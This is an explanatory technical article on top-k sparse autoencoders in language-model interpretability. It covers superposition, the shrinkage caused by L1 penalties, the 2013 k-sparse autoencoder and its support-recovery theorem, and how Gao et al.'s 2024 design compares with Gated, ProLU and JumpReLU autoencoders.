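# Top-k sparse autoencoders: how they are trained, how they scale, and what their features are worth

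## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model produces at one point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few fixed directions, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking its computation into parts.

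A top-k sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of at most k directions, where k is fixed in advance. The idea dates from 2013. It became prominent when Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it at OpenAI to train a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They were reacting to a 2023 design that controlled the number of directions with a penalty and had two faults that hindered larger experiments.

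### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each stage, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 512 in Pythia-70M, two small open models often used in this research. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, found that layers write features into particular subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read them.

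There is little reason to expect the individual entries of a residual stream vector to be interpretable. If we multiply the stream by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that read from it, the entries change but the model computes exactly what it did before. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a space as having no privileged basis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that the entries of the residual stream scored no better for interpretability than random directions.

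Neurons, the entries inside a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, are a more promising unit because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives the individual axes some significance. Yet many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and researchers still dispute how far it rules out interpreting neurons directly.

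### Superposition

One explanation is that the model has more to represent than it has room for. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this is inside a quotation". The explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly, which works because few features are present at once.

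In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case of superposition, two features stored in one dimension. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p, and the network stores only the difference between the two values. A positive difference indicates one feature and a negative difference the other. The readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 that is one input in 10,000, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. The scheme therefore needs both sparsity and a nonlinear step that discards values of the wrong sign.

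Features can share dimensions with much less interference in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

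It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models, and Elhage's group was also unsure. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose there are four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds to only one context, the lowest achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the lowest loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

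Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder's decomposition would be useful if it were faithful, sparse and interpretable, even if the hypothesis did not account for part of the model's computation.

### The autoencoder of 2023

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to recover the set from many examples. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and the set is the dictionary. Even when the dictionary is known, finding the sparsest combination that gives a particular vector is NP-hard in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods and chose a weaker one, an autoencoder that estimates the combination in a single step and can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find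 features that the language model could not extract with its own simple layers.

Cunningham's group and Bricken's published closely similar designs within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. In the version that Gao and colleagues later took as their baseline, an activation vector x with d entries goes through two steps:

    z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)
    x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the activation vector x, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is a list of n numbers, most of them zero after training. Each of the n coordinates is a *latent*, and n is the *width* of the autoencoder. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_pre back to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec form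 the dictionary.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases by gradient descent to make this loss small:

    loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared error term in the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values times a coefficient λ that the experimenter chooses, pushes most latents to zero. Each decoder direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstruction or the number of nonzero latents.

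Cunningham and colleagues trained mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, using 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a run took under an hour on one graphics processor. They used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions were identical. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096. They used separate matrices and found that latents with nearly the same decoder direction had encoder directions that were further apart, which helps distinguish similar inputs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean identical), which suggests that detecting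 a feature and writing it back are different tasks.

### How to describe a trained autoencoder

Most comparisons of autoencoders use two numbers. *L0* is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. *Normalised MSE* is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation vector. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the average.

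Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how well it predicts the next token. This measure is called the *downstream loss*. In an early test, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, and the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

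Some latents also stop activating during training. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every token, its output is always zero and no gradient reaches its weights, so ordinary training can rarely revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as *dead* after 10 million tokens without activating. Dead latents make the usable dictionary smaller than its nominal width, sometimes much smaller. In one of Cunningham's dictionaries for an MLP layer, with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score for interpretability. Bricken's group periodically reset dead latents to point at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The larger autoencoders of 2024 used better remedies.

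### Shrinkage

Experimenters would ideally penalise L0, the number of active latents. But gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly, because a small change to an active latent, such as from 2.0 to 1.9, doesn't change the count. They use an L1 penalty instead. Its slope is the same at every positive value, so it keeps pushing weak latents down until they reach zero, but it pushes equally hard on latents that should stay active.

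A single direction is enough to show the effect. Let the decoder direction have length 1, and let x be that direction times a positive number a. If the latent takes the value z, the reconstruction is off by a − z, and the loss is

    (a − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the derivative of the loss is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero at z = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at z = 2.5. At z = 3 the error term is zero and the penalty is 3, for a total of 3. At z = 2.5 the error term is 0.25 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total of 2.75. Training therefore moves the autoencoder away from a perfect reconstruction.

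The cut of λ/2 does not depend on a, so weak activations lose the largest share of their value. With λ still at 1, a true value of 1 becomes 0.5, and any value at or below 0.5 becomes zero. When several overlapping directions are active together, the amounts differ, but the penalty still pulls activations towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this shrinkage in a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B by calculating how much the reconstructions had to be rescaled to best fit the originals. The reconstructions were too small, and the bias grew with λ.

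The same group tried scaling the latents back up after training. They froze the directions of a trained autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, and most of the gap to an autoencoder they had redesigned from the start remained. They think the L1 penalty had also led training to worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

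### Sparsity by trial and error

The other fault is practical. λ sets the penalty on activity, but no formula gives the number of active latents that will result. That number depends on the scale of the data. If all the activation vectors are multiplied by ten, the same λ shrinks the latents only a tenth as much relative to their size. It also depends on how the error is calculated. Bricken's group averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector and Cunningham's group summed it, so the same λ amounts to a different penalty in each.

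An experimenter who wants 64 active latents per token therefore has to train at several values of λ, measure L0 each time, and pick the closest. This takes a lot of compute with large dictionaries, and it makes designs harder to compare. If a new design has a lower error than the old one but a higher L0, the improvement may come only from using more latents. To compare activation functions at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues had to estimate the penalised autoencoders' results by interpolating between runs.

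When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error rose smoothly as the number of active latents fell, with no bend in the curve to mark a preferred value. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. If so, any choice of sparsity is partly arbitrary, and being able to set it explicitly is an advantage.

The two faults also reinforce each other, because raising λ to get a sparser code increases the shrinkage. The top-k rule drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token. The experimenter therefore sets the number of active latents directly, and no penalty pulls their values towards zero.

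### A latent is only a candidate feature

Both 2023 groups called the units of their autoencoders features. "Latent" is the safer word, because a unit is a coordinate learned for reconstructing activation vectors, and it takes separate evidence to show that it matches anything the language model represents.

The best-documented early example of such evidence is a latent that responds to Arabic script, one of 4,096 in the autoencoder trained by Bricken and colleagues. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This was a real test because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, never on the model's output. The match is still imperfect, since the latent is inactive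 on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent is active.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's latents explain anything. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible vector, but it would be a lookup table and would explain nothing. At ordinary widths, training to reduce reconstruction error can make the latents worse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, it merges parts of the correlated features into one latent. For example, if "French" usually occurs with "formal", a latent for French will have a smaller average error if it also contains some of the direction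 for formality. They think both conditions almost certainly hold in large language models.

Preserving the model's behaviour is stronger evidence than a low squared error that a reconstruction captures how the model works, but it isn't sufficient. Shi and colleagues distinguish replacing an activation vector without changing what the model does from explaining how the model does it. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour even if the original computation works differently.

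A latent can be easy to describe without being informative about the model. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with randomised weights, which has learned nothing about language. They then had the language model Claude describe each latent and use the description to predict where the latent would be active. The median latent from the random network scored higher on this test than the median latent from the trained one. Many of the random network's latents responded only to a single token, which made them easy to describe. Human raters, who also looked at each latent's effect on the output, preferred the latents from the trained model.

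## The first k-sparse autoencoder (2013)

Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced the top-k rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, first circulated in 2013. They were working with images rather than language models, and wanted features that would help a classifier recognise them. They also wanted to find out how much sparsity could achieve by itself. Earlier methods had combined it with penalties, random sampling and special activation functions.

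### The algorithm

The encoder and decoder share one weight matrix W, an arrangement known as tied weights, and its columns are the dictionary directions. The latents are linear, with no ReLU. For each input x, a training step goes as follows:

1. Compute z = Wᵀx + b, which is the inner product of x with every direction, plus a bias.
2. Keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b′ and the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
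4. Backpropagate the error through the k surviving latents only, and update the weights.

Once the k latents are fixed, everything else in the network is linear, so the selection is its only nonlinearity.

After training, Makhzani and Frey encoded images with more active latents, αk instead of k, and chose α on validation data. Their best result on handwritten digits used k = 25 in training and α = 3, so the classifier received 75 active latents per image. They had no theory for this, but other researchers had also found that classifiers often do better with a softer encoding than the one used to train the dictionary. However, Gao and colleagues later found that top-k codes can overfit to the k used in training.

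### The derivation from sparse coding

Classical sparse coding alternates between two jobs: finding a sparse code for each input with the dictionary fixed, and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. For the first job, Makhzani and Frey started from an existing algorithm, iterative thresholding with inversion. It begins with z = 0 and repeats two steps:

- **Support estimation.** Take the k largest entries of z + Wᵀ(x − Wz). Their positions are the current guess at the support, the set of directions that make up x.
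- **Inversion.** Find the values on those k directions that reconstruct x with the least squared error. This requires inverting a k × k matrix.

In the first round z is zero, so the support estimate is the k largest entries of Wᵀx. A k-sparse autoencoder computes this estimate in its forward pass (the bias only corrects for the mean of the data) and stops after one round. Instead of inverting a matrix, it takes a single gradient descent step on the encoder weights, which moves them towards the least-squares solution. The same backward pass updates the dictionary. One training step therefore does both parts of sparse coding, using only matrix multiplication and sorting.

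Stopping early leaves interference between latents. If the true code is z, then Wᵀx equals z plus (WᵀW − I)z, where I is the identity matrix. The extra term vanishes when the directions are perpendicular. They cannot all be perpendicular when there are more directions than dimensions, so each latent picks up a little of every active direction that overlaps with its own. The full algorithm reduces this error over later rounds, but the autoencoder has to select the right latents in the first round.

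### When one step is enough

Makhzani and Frey proved that one step suffices if the directions overlap little enough. They measured overlap by the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions. Suppose that x = Wz exactly, that every direction has length 1, and that z has k positive entries, of which z₁ is the largest and z_k the smallest. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if

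    kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx are exactly the true support.

The proof compares the lowest possible output of an active latent with the highest possible output of an inactive one. The output of latent i is the sum, over the active directions j, of z_j times the inner product of directions i and j.

- An active latent receives its own value, which is at least z_k. Each of the other k − 1 active directions can subtract at most μz₁. Its output is therefore at least z_k − kμz₁.
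- An inactive latent has no value of its own. It receives at most μz₁ from each of the k active directions, so its output is at most kμz₁.

Every active latent beats every inactive one if z_k − kμz₁ is at least kμz₁, and rearranging this gives the condition.

When k = 3, μ = 0.1 and the active values are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, the theorem applies because kμ is 0.3, which is less than z_k/(2z₁) = 0.35. The weakest active latent has an output of at least 0.7 − 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.8) = 0.52, and an inactive latent can reach at most 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.25, so the top-k rule picks the right three latents. Their values are less certain, since the output for the true value 1.0 can be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.15.

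The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the third value falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.25 and the theorem no longer applies. But the selection is still correct, because the weakest active output is at least 0.32 and the strongest inactive one is at most 0.23. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) extends the theorem to negative values, using absolute size to rank outputs, and to noisy inputs, where the noise reduces the margin.

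### How far the guarantee reaches

A calculation that Makhzani and Frey did not make shows how little the theorem covers at the scale of language models. The Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, sets a minimum for the coherence of any n directions in d dimensions:

    μ ≥ √( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

The smallest possible μ for 131,072 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream is about 0.036. When all active values are equal, the theorem requires kμ ≤ ½, so it covers at most k = 13. If the weakest active value is half the strongest, the limit is k = 6. The limit will be lower for real dictionaries, because μ depends only on the closest pair of directions. Among 131,072 random directions, that pair would have an inner product of about 0.23, so the theorem would cover at most k = 2.

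In practice the encoder can do much better than its guarantee, because the proof assumes that all the interference acts in the worst direction, while usually most of it cancels. With the same random directions and ten active values of 1, the interference on a given latent is typically about 0.11. The largest output among the inactive latents is then about 0.5, and the top-k rule almost always picks the right ten. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves a similar result for a single layer of ReLU units, which finds the support with high probability if the active values are random and the dictionary is incoherent.

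Makhzani and Frey also argued that training itself makes the dictionary incoherent. They reasoned that when the reconstruction error approaches zero, the encoder must be finding the support, so the dictionary must be incoherent enough. This doesn't follow, because a low error shows only that the chosen directions rebuild the input, which other sets of directions might also do. An encoder can also find the support when the dictionary doesn't meet the incoherence condition.

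### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an autoencoder learns one encoding function and reuses it. Statisticians call this reuse amortised inference. The *amortisation gap* is the accuracy lost this way, compared with the best code an unrestricted algorithm could find.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this gap is never zero for an encoder made of one matrix followed by a ReLU, provided there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The gap exists even when a slower algorithm could recover every code exactly. They left top-k autoencoders to future work, but the core of the argument carries over. If a top-k encoder always returned the exact values, latent 1 would have to give the same output whether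 feature 1 was present alone or with feature 2, so feature 2 could contribute nothing to it. The same would hold for every pair, so N features would produce N independent signals. That is impossible because the signals all pass through an activation vector with fewer than N entries.

This worst-case result is compatible with Makhzani and Frey's theorem, which guarantees the right support (which entries are nonzero) but not the right values. The result implies that some codes must be wrong, though most may be nearly right.

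It is less clear whether top-k chooses the support better than other one-step encoders. When directions overlap, the probability that one feature is present depends on whether another already accounts for the input. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved that encoders cannot in general compute this probability if they compute each latent from a single projection of the input, without reference to the other latents. Top-k falls outside their proof because each latent competes with all the others. But this competition is crude, because it ranks the latents without subtracting what the selected ones already explain. The matching pursuit autoencoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution from the input, and repeats the search on what is left.

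*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the gap for a top-k autoencoder with a sparsely connected dictionary. The trained encoder and a one-shot form of matching pursuit chose supports that overlapped by about 82%. Matching pursuit also solved for the best values on its support, which lowered the relative error by 0.024 and cut the speed by a factor of 2.6.

A better encoder may not help much if the dictionary is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on data generated from known features, then replaced the encoders with an iterative algorithm. This barely improved recovery of the features, but the same algorithm recovered them almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. They concluded that the autoencoders failed mainly at learning the dictionary directions.

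The evidence from language models is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues compared three encoders on GPT-2 small, all trained with an L1 penalty. Latents from an iterative encoder were about as interpretable as those from an ordinary one, with median scores near 0.6 on an automated test, though they suspected they had trained the iterative encoder poorly. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored 0.83. Vafaii's group changed both the encoder and the way the dictionary learns. With 524,000 latents on the open model Gemma-2-2B, their best single latents classified text with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for a one-step relative of top-k trained on the same amount of text. Their method took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a different one-step relative of top-k.

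### Results on images

Makhzani and Frey tested their features on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories. They trained each autoencoder without labels, with 1,000 latents for MNIST and 4,000 for NORB. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on its latents.

| Input to the classifier | MNIST error | NORB error |
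|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81% | 10.6% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| k-sparse, high k | 1.54% (k = 40) | 10.4% (k = 200) |
| k-sparse, medium k | 1.35% (k = 25) | 8.6% (k = 150) |
| k-sparse, low k | 2.10% (k = 10) | 9.5% (k = 75) |

The paper compared the k-sparse autoencoder with the standard feature learners of the time: a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is an older probabilistic network; a dropout autoencoder, which trains with half its hidden units switched off at random; and a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore images with 20% of their pixels missing. The k-sparse autoencoder beat all of them on both collections, but only when k was well chosen. At k = 10 on MNIST, it did worse than all of them.

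Pictures of the learned directions, which changed with k, suggest why. With k = 100 on MNIST, each direction was a small local mark, too primitive for a linear classifier to use well. At k = 40 the directions were longer pen strokes. At k = 10 they were close to whole digits rather than parts, because ten directions had to account for the entire image.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Makhzani and Frey used the autoencoder only to initialise a classifier and then trained the whole network on labels. On MNIST the error was 1.08%, against 1.05% for the dropout autoencoder. With two hidden layers it was 0.97% against 0.85%.

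### Dead latents and the schedule for k

At low k, some latents stopped learning. In the first few passes through the data, other latents each came to represent a group of similar images, much as k-means clustering assigns points to centres. These latents continued to be selected and improved. The rest never reached the top k, so they received no gradient.

Makhzani and Frey trained all the latents even at low k by starting with a high k and lowering it. For a target of k = 15 on MNIST, they started at k = 100, where every latent had a good chance of being selected. They then decreased k linearly to 15 over the first half of training and held it there for the second half.

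Later in 2014, Makhzani and Frey tried a different remedy in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. For each latent, they kept only the largest few per cent of its activations across a batch of inputs. Every latent therefore had some activations kept in every batch, but the number of active latents per input was no longer fixed. The MNIST error fell to 1.20%, although this autoencoder had twice as many latents and they used a different linear classifier.

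Latents excluded from the top k can also recover without help. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracked such latents in a later top-k design. Their encoder weights received no gradient, but the outputs of the selected latents gradually fell, which let the excluded ones enter the top k. In one experiment, the excluded latents revived within about 200,000 training steps. The later design also had a ReLU, and latents that it had set to zero stayed dead when the experimenters froze the bias.

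Lowering k during training remained useful at a much larger scale. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 autoencoders on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. With k fixed from the start, some latents did not activate until halfway through training. The team therefore started with k equal to the dimension of the activation vector and reduced it to the target over the first 10% of steps. Dead latents were then rarely a problem, and the team did not use an auxiliary loss such as AuxK, which Gao's group used to revive dead latents.

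## The top-k activation function in Gao et al. (2024)

Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU and the L1 penalty in the 2023 autoencoder with the top-k rule. Unlike Makhzani and Frey, they kept separate matrices for encoding and decoding.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The whole design takes three lines:

    z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))
    x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
    loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder gives each of the n latents a score, which is the inner product of x − b_pre with that latent's encoder direction. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same linear map as before, and squared error is the whole main loss. (A small auxiliary term, AuxK, trains dead latents.)

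Without the penalty, the decoder directions no longer need to have length 1, but Gao et al. kept the constraint because it slightly lowered the error. It also makes the ranking easier to interpret, because a latent's value is then the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, and the rule therefore keeps the k largest contributions.

The equations also leave out the encoder bias b_enc. In a test on GPT-2 small, adding it back did not change the final error. Training converged slightly more slowly without it, but Gao et al. suspected the learning rate might be responsible and did not check.

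### A small example

Suppose that x − b_pre = (3, 1), that k = 2, and that there are four latents whose encoder and decoder directions match.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | no |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 | no |

Without b_pre, the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08). It differs from the input by (1.56, 1.08), so the squared error is 3.6. Latents 1 and 2, with values 3 and 1, would have reconstructed the input exactly.

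The error comes from the overlap between directions 1 and 3, whose inner product is 0.6. Each latent's activation is how far the input extends along its own direction. Because the two directions overlap, both activations include part of the same component of the input, and the decoder adds that part twice.

A different encoder can fix this without changing the dictionary, either by changing which latents the rule keeps or by changing their values. For the first, suppose latent 3 keeps its decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) but gets the encoder direction (−1/3, 3/2). Its score on an input of exactly (0.6, 0.8) is still 1, but its score on (3, 1) falls to 0.5, so the rule keeps latents 1 and 2 and the error is zero. For the second, the encoder can keep latents 1 and 3 but give them the values 2.25 and 1.25 rather than 3 and 2.6, which also rebuilds (3, 1) exactly.

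Neither repair is possible if the encoder and decoder matrices must match, because changing an encoder direction would also change the dictionary. Gao et al. therefore started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and let them diverge during training. The amortisation gap implies that no linear encoder gets every input right, but one that is not tied to the decoder can learn to discount common overlaps.

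Some later top-k work has tied the weights again. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the transpose of the encoder as the decoder, which halves the number of trainable weights, and describes the loss in performance as minimal. It cites Cunningham and colleagues in support, but their work used L1-penalised autoencoders and did not test the top-k rule.

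### How gradients reach the weights

As in the 2013 version, only the selected latents receive gradients. A tiny change in the scores almost never changes which latents are in the top k, so training treats the selection as fixed. In a short PyTorch implementation on a personal website, Stevens writes the function as the scores multiplied by a mask of ones and zeros.

For a latent i that the rule keeps, with decoder direction dᵢ, the gradients are:

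    with respect to its value:              gᵢ = 2 dᵢ · (x̂ − x)
    with respect to its encoder direction:  gᵢ (x − b_pre)
    with respect to its decoder direction:  2 zᵢ (x̂ − x)

In the example, g is 3.12 for latent 1 and 3.6 for latent 3. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers both scores. One step on the encoder alone, with a learning rate of 0.01, lowers the first from 3 to 2.69 and the second from 2.6 to 2.24, and the squared error falls from 3.6 to 1.69. If we repeat the step on this input, the scores approach 2.25 and 1.25.

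The rule never selects latent 2, because its score stays at 1 and the score of latent 3 never drops below 1.25. The gradient improves the values of the selected latents but does not indicate whether other latents would have been a better choice. In real training the selection does change, because each latent's encoder direction also moves in response to many other inputs.

### The extra ReLU

The equations allow negative latents, since the k largest scores could include some below zero, so Gao et al. also apply a ReLU in their code. They found that the training curves with and without it were indistinguishable, because the k largest scores are almost always positive at reasonable values of k. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the ReLU changes the output only if fewer than 0.1% of the scores are positive.

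The ReLU can come before or after the selection. Either order keeps the k largest positive scores, or all of the positive scores if there are fewer than k. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains top-k autoencoders on image models, puts the ReLU first.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) instead defines TopK as ranking by absolute size, and adds that a ReLU can be applied "implicitly or explicitly". In the example, this rule would keep latents 1 and 4, with scores of 3 and −3. Their directions are opposites, so the reconstruction would be (6, 0), with a squared error of 10. If a ReLU followed, it would remove latent 4 and leave only one active latent. Under this definition, the result therefore depends on whether a ReLU is applied and whether it comes before or after the ranking.

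### A threshold that changes with every token

A JumpReLU is an activation function that passes values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Gao et al. (2024) point out that the top-k rule without an encoder bias is a JumpReLU whose threshold is reset for each token so that exactly k latents pass. On the input (3, 1), any threshold between 1 and 2.6 gives the same result as k = 2.

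Whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. On the input (3, 1), latent 2 is off with a score of 1 because two other latents score higher. On the input (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 0.6, 0.8, 1 and −0.6, so latent 2 is on with a score of only 0.8. An inactive latent therefore doesn't always mean that its feature is absent, since the feature may be present but weaker than k others.

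The moving threshold also means that the input's scale doesn't affect which latents are active. If x − b_pre doubles, every score doubles, the same latents stay active, and the reconstruction of x − b_pre doubles too. With a fixed threshold, a weak input may activate no latents. This difference matters less in Gao et al.'s experiments than it might elsewhere, because they rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it.

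### Gated, ProLU and JumpReLU autoencoders

Other researchers were working on shrinkage at about the same time, and their designs also separate whether a latent activates from how strongly it activates. A ReLU autoencoder uses one number for both. Suppose a latent often has a score of about 1 when its feature is absent. The encoder can suppress these false activations with a bias of −1, but the bias also subtracts 1 from every genuine activation, so 2.6 becomes 1.6.

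A Gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate score that determines whether the latent is active and a magnitude that sets its value when it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it does not shrink the values. The gate is a step function, which passes no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a loss term that trains the positive gate scores to reconstruct the input too. This term raises the compute for a training step by up to 50%. At many of the sites they tested in language models, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions equally well.

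ProLU outputs a latent's score unchanged if the score is positive both before and after a learned bias is added, and outputs zero otherwise. The bias therefore sets a threshold without reducing the values above it. The true gradient with respect to the bias is zero, because a slight change in the threshold almost never changes the output. In *ProLU: A Nonlinearity for Sparse Autoencoders*, Taggart (2024) tried two artificial gradients instead. One copies the gradient of an ordinary ReLU, and the other uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the step as if it had a slope. Taggart kept a sparsity penalty on the values and was unsure why the method worked. One possibility was that the artificial gradients happened to push towards fewer active latents more directly than the L1 penalty does.

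With a negative bias, ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU, and Gao et al. treated the two as one design. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the autoencoders now called JumpReLU a month after Gao et al.'s paper. These autoencoders learn one threshold per latent and penalise L0 directly instead of L1.

L0 has no useful gradient on a single token, but its average over many tokens does. If a latent's threshold rises slightly, the latent turns off on the few tokens where its score was just above the threshold. This usually raises the reconstruction error on those tokens, but removes a penalty of λ from each. JumpReLU training estimates both effects from tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The effects balance, and the threshold stops moving, when a latent at its threshold improves the reconstruction by λ on average. A JumpReLU threshold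 therefore depends on how useful the latent is across the data, unlike the top-k threshold, which depends on the scores of the other latents on the same token.

### How top-k compared

Gao et al. first fixed the width at 32,768 latents and compared reconstruction error across a range of L0. At the same sparsity, top-k had a lower error than ReLU and ProLU and about the same error as Gated.

Gao et al. then fixed L0 at 128 and varied the width of the dictionary. The error fell faster with width for top-k than for ReLU, so top-k's advantage grew.

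Top-k's lead over Gated appeared when Gao et al. measured downstream loss. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, top-k harmed the model's predictions less at a given L0 than any other design. At L0 = 128, top-k also had the lowest downstream loss among autoencoders with the same squared error. Its remaining errors therefore seem to fall in directions that affect the language model's predictions less. Gao et al. reported a consistent result on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs.

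The comparison looks reasonably fair. For each alternative on GPT-2 small, the OpenAI group tried at least three learning rates and five penalty strengths, and trained for 38 to 51 billion tokens, counting repeated passes over the data. The alternatives had a similar number of dead latents to top-k or fewer, so dead latents do not explain the gap. The group added in an Alignment Forum discussion that top-k had consistently outperformed every alternative they tried in extensive small-scale tests.

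One weak point concerns ProLU. With the straight-through gradient on GPT-2 small, its L0 stayed below 25 even when the penalty was small, so any estimate of its performance at L0 = 128 on that model is an extrapolation.

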